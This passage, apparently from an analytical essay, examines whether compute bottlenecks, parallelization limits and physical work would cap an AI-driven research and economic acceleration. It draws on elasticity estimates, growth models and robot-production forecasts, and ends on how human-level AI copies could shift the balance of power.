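- **Full automation.** People always keep some share of the tasks, however small.
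- **A ceiling.** Returns stay the same at every level of technology, so the model can show whether acceleration would last but not how far AI would get.

### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The most important of these omissions is experiments, because AI researchers may have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power were 0.7, a figure Erdil and Barnett take from American factories, research would be limited to about five times its current pace.

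In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory figure with one from AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. The companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, which suggests that computing power can substitute for researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be plausible.

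Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power. The largest models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but companies kept paying for them. Measured this way, the elasticity was about zero. More researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more large experiments, and an explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find.

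The data don't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant over time, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

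Tom Davidson takes the other side in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He asks how fast software could improve if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips. If thinking and computing power count equally, the answer is

top speed = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the current speed

where σ is now the elasticity between thinking and computing power.

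| Elasticity | Top speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, because he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. They could catch bugs before running anything, stop failing experiments early, and test ideas on much smaller models. He admits this is a judgement, and that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed of progress.

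Some of Davidson's other arguments rely less on intuition. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that the world's capacity to run those has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good reason to doubt the estimate of zero. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power and research staff both grew throughout that decade.

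Davidson also points out that the economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. A software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and the AI workers would also become smarter and faster.

Another weakness of the top-speed formula is that it takes today's mix of people and chips as its baseline. For a company with the same chips but only one researcher, the formula with an elasticity of 0.83 implies that hiring any number of colleagues could never make progress more than 32 times as fast as that one person working alone. The true limit depends on whether people or chips are scarcer at the start, which the elasticity does not measure.

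If the elasticity is below 1, research effort approaches a maximum while each discovery keeps getting harder, so the loop has to stall eventually unless ideas start getting easier to find. The dispute is about how much progress comes first. Erdil and Barnett's figure implies less than one order of magnitude. In Davidson's preferred range, scarce chips hardly matter until AI has raised the total amount of thinking about 100,000-fold. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year.

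### What AI already does in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day, and that OpenAI still called people central to AI development.

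The uneven results fit Tadepalli's picture, in which the tasks AI does badly limit the value of the tasks it does well. The average may also somewhat overstate the agents' ability, if researchers mostly assign work they expect an agent to manage.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar shift, in which the company is giving AI a growing share of its development work. But Anthropic says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that it is "not inevitable" that it will become able to. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic has also sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. That is close to the measure of capability that Tadepalli needed, but Anthropic published only the totals.

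These figures don't settle the dispute about experiments. A more direct test would compare how much computing power AI and human researchers need to reach the same experimental result. An AI that needed half as much could run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which is the kind of substitution Davidson expects. But good judgement on small experiments might not reduce the need for very large ones.

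The companies' measurements show that AI is speeding up research now, but they are much weaker evidence about r, which depends on how quickly later improvements get harder to find. On the day AI takes over the research, the AIs in a loop with r at 0.7 could have the same success rate on every task as those in a loop with r at 1.4. If the first doubling of software took a month, the second would take 41 days with r at 0.7 and 25 days with r at 1.4. The difference would show up within a few months, but by then there might be little time to act on it. The value of r could also fall later, once the AIs had made the easier discoveries.

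In a note for METR (2026), two of its researchers describe ways an acceleration could stall. Data, chips for training or chips for experiments could run short, or AI's gains could prove useful only for AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

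### Slower loops after a stall

All the calculations of r so far hold the stock of chips fixed. In practice companies keep buying chips, and this changes what a stall looks like. If the number of AI researchers rises in step with both software and chips, then in the long run

software growth = r × (software growth + chip growth)

which rearranges to

software growth = r/(1 − r) × chip growth

With r at 0.7, software grows 2.33 times as fast as the stock of chips. If that stock doubles every year, software doubles about every five months, and the two together grow about tenfold a year, which is roughly the recent growth rate of effective compute. A loop that would stall on a fixed stock of chips can therefore sustain exponential growth as long as the stock grows exponentially.

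AI could also speed up the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues describe two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Their estimates of the chance that each loop would produce accelerating progress set aside obstacles such as regulation and war:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration on its own | Chance together with the earlier loops |
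|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce the chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

The slower loops seem less likely to stall because their returns look higher. For chip technology, the historical record suggests that each doubling of research has produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer from extra thinking alone, but probably still more than one. For chip production, if robots can build more robots and everything else a factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then pushes the returns above one, unless raw materials become scarce faster than technology can compensate.

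These loops could also restart the software loop. Better chips may make previously impractical algorithms usable, and more chips can run more experiments, which the software loop would need if a shortage of experiments were holding it back.

Bottlenecks could slow the wider loops too. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back growth. Without that assumption, growth trails off as more AI workers do the same limited set of tasks, unless AI takes on new tasks quickly enough to compensate. This is Tadepalli's capability condition applied to the whole economy, where many of the remaining tasks are physical. Davidson and colleagues expect chip production to be the last loop that AI takes over, partly because robotics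 has advanced relatively slowly.

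## What human-level AI could change through numbers and speed

AI could level off near human ability, either because its training methods stop producing improvements or because human thinking is already close to the best possible. No AI system would then have ideas beyond those of the best human experts. But companies could still run millions of copies of each system, at speeds much faster than a human brain.

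### The falling price of mental work

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* describes a future of "cognitive industrialization," in which mental work becomes a cheap, standard commodity, much as mechanical work did after the industrial revolution. This requires only that today's AI keep getting cheaper to run, not that it become more capable.

Two trends drive the cost down. For six decades, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability, by a factor of about three a year. Together they cut costs about 4.5-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to four:

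cost after n years = cost today / 4^n

| Years from now | Both trends continue | Only chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 | $977,000 | $132 million |
| 8 | $15,300 | $39 million |
| 10 | $950 | $17 million |

Some OpenAI researchers were using $23,000 of AI a day in 2026. If costs fell fourfold a year, the same usage would cost about $22 a day five years later.

The difference between the two columns shows how much depends on algorithms. If AI levelled off because researchers had run out of ideas, they might run out of ways to make it cheaper too. But methods like distillation could keep cutting costs for years after quality had stopped rising. Since 2023, prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, more than the fourfold rate. Some of that came from price competition, which can't continue indefinitely.

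*From AGI to ASI* points out that cheaper AI would not always mean lower spending. In cyber-defence, attackers would use more AI as it got cheaper, and defenders would have to respond.

### A much larger research workforce

The amount of human research grows by at most about 4 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the "AI population", the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run, has been growing about 25-fold a year. Efficiency gains contribute a factor of 10 and additional computing power a factor of 2.5. If the efficiency gain were instead threefold, the figure given in *From AGI to ASI*, the AI population would grow 7.5-fold a year.

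The estimate is compatible with a ceiling on AI quality, because it assumes that developers use all their progress to run more copies rather than smarter ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative case, in which the largest training runs stop growing, other progress slows and AI research labour grows only fivefold a year.

One scenario starts with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. The world has about 10 million human researchers and 8 billion people.

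| AI researchers outnumber | If they grow 25-fold a year | If they grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All human researchers | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| All living people | 3.5 years | 7 years |

The post that introduced *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, even without self-improving software and even if computing power soon stopped growing.

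Some of this labour would be wasted on duplicate work. If doubling the number of researchers made science only 23 percent faster, as in the median run of Forethought's simulation of AI research, a tenfold speed-up would take about 2,150 times as much research labour. The AI workforce would grow that much in 2.4 years at the faster rate and 4.8 years at the slower one, and it would have to keep growing as discoveries got harder. So the forecast could hold even if much of this effort were wasted, as long as a shortage of labour is what limits research.

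MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains from AI in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

Specialised programs already surpass people at some tasks, and they would still do so if AI's general abilities levelled off at human level. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to determine as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. These predictions don't replace every experiment on a protein. Millions of human-level AI researchers could build and use many more tools like AlphaFold.

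### Speed without greater intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers does. For example, a program that has learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly won't play any better if it runs a million times faster.

Hutter imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer and everything in it ran faster, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. If extra computing power were used to add inhabitants instead, no individual would become more intelligent, but the larger society could produce more inventions a year. It might also become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, though Hutter finds it unclear how far that effect would go.

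AI scientists would think faster, but the cells and materials they study would not speed up. Hutter expects a mind in this situation to make better decisions because it can think longer about each observation, but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information.

A project might need nine months of thought and three months of experiments. An AI scientist that thinks 100 times as fast as a human would finish the thinking in less than three days, but the experiments would still take three months, so the whole project would go only 3.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would increase the speedup only to four times. To the AI scientist, the three months of experiments would feel like 25 years, which leaves plenty of time to plan the next ones well. Extra copies of it could also run experiments in parallel, unless one experiment depends on the result of another.

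Hutter points out that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, we could understand these fast minds by recording them and playing the recording in slow motion. He doubts that people are so close to the limit. Even if they were, we would understand the minds late, because one day of activity at 100 times human speed would take more than three months to watch.

### How many researchers can work at once

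A furniture factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many chairs, but a research team that doubles in size gains almost nothing if the new researchers repeat the others' work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models neglect this problem. The models allow for diminishing returns but assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make a change, test it and learn from the result several times.

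He proposes a limit:

useful research = the smaller of the research labour available and the amount that current tools can coordinate

Large numbers of AI researchers would need tools that let them work in parallel, such as simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that divides a project among AI agents. If a field had 10 million AI researchers but its tools could support only one million, the other nine million would add nothing. If the tools improved as fast as the workforce grew, this limit wouldn't matter. If they improved more slowly, an explosion could take longer, or progress could speed up and then continue at a steady rate.

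Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read all their results at once. *From AGI to ASI* adds that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so an organisation would need fewer layers of management. But identical copies share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

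A ceiling on AI's quality would make Trammell's limit more important. He says AI could also speed up research by developing better judgement about what to investigate, which doesn't require more researchers. If AI's judgement could never be much better than the best human's, progress would depend more on the number of researchers.

Numbers can be a poor substitute for skill. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four leading players suggesting options. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the match to argue that smarter AI would be worth more than extra copies, but it also suggests that extra copies may achieve little if AI can't become smarter. However, voting is a crude way to use so many players, and research is easier to divide than a chess move.

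Hardly anyone has studied how many AI researchers could work together productively. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, then finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

### When physical work holds back the economy

Most of the economy also depends on physical things. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely good brain who still couldn't reach a ball that was too far away. He and the economist Ioana Marinescu built a model around this idea in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). It divides production into intelligence, which covers everything people can do remotely, and physical work, which requires a body or a machine on site. Teaching needs both, because a school with perfect lesson plans still needs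 classrooms and someone to manage them.

Total output Y combines physical output P and intelligence I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ reflects the importance of physical work, and ρ reflects how easily intelligence can replace it. When ρ is below zero, neither is productive without the other. Kording and Marinescu's baseline uses τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6.

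Physical output comes from machines and buildings (M) and workers (W):

P = [0.7M^(−0.67) + 0.3W^(−0.67)]^(−1/0.67)

Intelligence comes from AI (A) and from people (H) doing the share of mental tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI does a share m of those tasks, then

I = [m^0.45 A^0.55 + (1 − m)^0.45 H^0.55]^(0.94/0.55)

Once AI does all of them, this simplifies to I = A^0.94, so ten times as much AI gives 8.7 times as much intelligence.

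Suppose P and I both start at 1 and physical output never changes. As intelligence grows, total output approaches a ceiling:

| Intelligence | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 |

Going from a thousand times as much intelligence to a million times adds only about 6 percent to output. The ceiling is

highest possible output = (physical sector's starting share of income)^(1/ρ) × starting output

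which is 11.2 times the starting level when the share is 20 percent. If every office worker moved into physical work and used the existing machines and buildings, the baseline values would make physical output 1.7 times as large and raise the ceiling to about 19.

Kording and Marinescu conclude that AI's effects will be significant but limited, contradicting the idea of an economic singularity. Their model supports that conclusion, but the limit is high enough that the economy would be transformed before growth leveled off. If intelligence grew tenfold a year, most of an 11-fold rise in output would come within two years, and growth would be below 5 percent by the fourth year. At 2 percent growth a year, the same rise would take more than 120 years.

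The ceiling also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu chose τ to illustrate a particular pattern in wages, and took ρ from studies of labour and capital in American factories. They test other values too, and those values imply very different ceilings:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if τ = 0.2 | Ceiling if τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 5 times | 2.9 times |
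| 0.6 (ρ = −0.67) | 11 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.91 (ρ = −0.1) | 9.8 million times | 36,000 times |

All these economies level off, but only some do so at a disappointingly low output. A ceiling of three to five times current output would be a large gain, but much smaller than the industrial revolution's.

The best evidence for a low ceiling comes from computers and the internet. Computing became enormously cheaper, yet in the 1990s and 2000s these technologies added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth. This suggests cheap information processing alone doesn't transform an economy. But computers left most mental tasks to people (in the model's terms, m stayed low), so their record doesn't show what would happen if AI could do nearly all of them. Kording and Marinescu also cite a late-2024 survey in which generative AI saved its users 5.4 percent of their working time,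 or 1.4 percent across all workers. This is weaker evidence because the AI of that time could do far less unaided than human-level AI could.

The model also shows that wages don't always rise with output. With a fixed amount of AI, wages in the baseline rise as automation begins and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

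### Whether more experts could build radical technology

Forecasts of a transformed world often mention technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly light speed. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) points out that these forecasts assume the world lacks such technologies mainly because it has too few brilliant workers. Few people have checked this by estimating how hard any particular technology would be to build.

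They suggest choosing one technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long the work would take. For example, they propose imagining a billion AI systems at least as good as top human experts. They intend this as a lower bound on what superintelligence could do, but it is close to the actual situation if AI quality stops near human level.

Such estimates can be useful even when the technology is decades away. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that this is a hand-picked success. The essay also gives reason to stop assuming that a lack of skilled workers is the main obstacle, but doesn't show that the assumption is false. Its one public example of the kind of study it calls for suggests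 that change could be rapid. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

### Automating physical work too

Binder's result depends on robots, and Kording and Marinescu's model assumes that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work. A reader of Kording's post objected that poor control software may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case better AI would quickly improve them too. A ceiling on the quality of AI's thinking wouldn't prevent this, because a robot would need only human-level ability to move and handle objects as well as a skilled worker.

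In the model, doubling both physical output and intelligence doubles total output, so the ceiling rises as robots take on physical work. Kording and Marinescu reply that some tasks would probably remain too expensive to automate, or that regulation would reserve them for people. These tasks would take the place of physical work in the equation. But they might be a small part of the economy. If they initially accounted for 5 percent of income, the baseline ceiling would be about 89 times the starting output. At 1 percent, it would be about 1,000 times.

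The evidence on robots is mixed. Kording and Marinescu note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, a decline of only about 5 percent a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that Chinese makers of four-legged robots undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent. They also describe cases where better software makes up for simple hardware, including robots that do precise work with basic grippers.

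Building robots takes time. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory can open in six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. The current supply of precision gears for robot joints would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, creating enormous demand for them. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. Billions of people do physical work, and building a billion robots would take a century at 10 million a year. If production doubled every year from that level, it would take about seven years.

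These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Changing either assumption could make the expansion faster. If robots become good enough, the physical bottleneck looks more like a delay of several years than a permanent limit. Output could level off during the delay and then start rising again.

### What current growth figures show

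The American economy is growing quickly, but not at a transformative rate. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) reported annualised growth of 4.3 percent. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

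So AI has not yet transformed the American economy. But these figures are a poor guide to what human-level AI would do, because people still do most mental work. The growth figure also includes spending on new data centres, which counts towards output whether or not the AI inside them is useful.

The figures also can't show which version of Kording and Marinescu's model is right. If intelligence rises by 5 percent and physical output stays the same, total output rises by 3.96 percent when ρ is −1 and by 3.98 percent when ρ is −0.1. That difference is too small to detect in national statistics, yet total output levels off at five times its starting level with the first value of ρ and at almost ten million times with the second.

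Labour data may give earlier signs of change. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so they suggest watching that share. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, from the International Business Times (2026), reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Automation could be the cause, but profits could also have risen for other reasons.

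### Which standards human-level AI could meet

A single human-level system would not meet the capability standard, because it would not be far better than the best people, but a large group of them might. *From AGI to ASI* argues that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. That is plausible in fields where researchers can divide up the work and check results quickly. The argument fails if the copies keep making the same mistakes, cannot be coordinated well, or have to wait for slow experiments.

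The economic standard could also be met. The baseline model allows an 11-fold rise in output even if physical work never expands. A low ceiling on output would prevent this, but it would require both that intelligence is a very poor substitute for physical work and that robots remain too expensive or too clumsy to do that work. Mental tasks that AI never learned to do would also limit output, because people would still have to do them.

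Slow adoption would probably delay the economic change without preventing it. Kording and Marinescu cite a report that only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools. Rules also add delays. The American drug regulator, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, however quickly scientists finish their work. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that its framework will hold unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. If the 11-fold rise took 50 years, the economy would grow by about 5 percent a year. That is far from an explosion, but it would still be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which also took generations.

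The power standard is the easiest to meet because it depends on who has more AI workers, and many of those workers would need no new factories. A government with ten million expert-level AI hackers, analysts and propagandists could overwhelm one with ten thousand human experts. The government with the AI workers would also depend less on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Cheap AI would reduce this danger if everyone could afford similar numbers of copies, but a government or company that owned most of the chips they run on could still run most of the workers.
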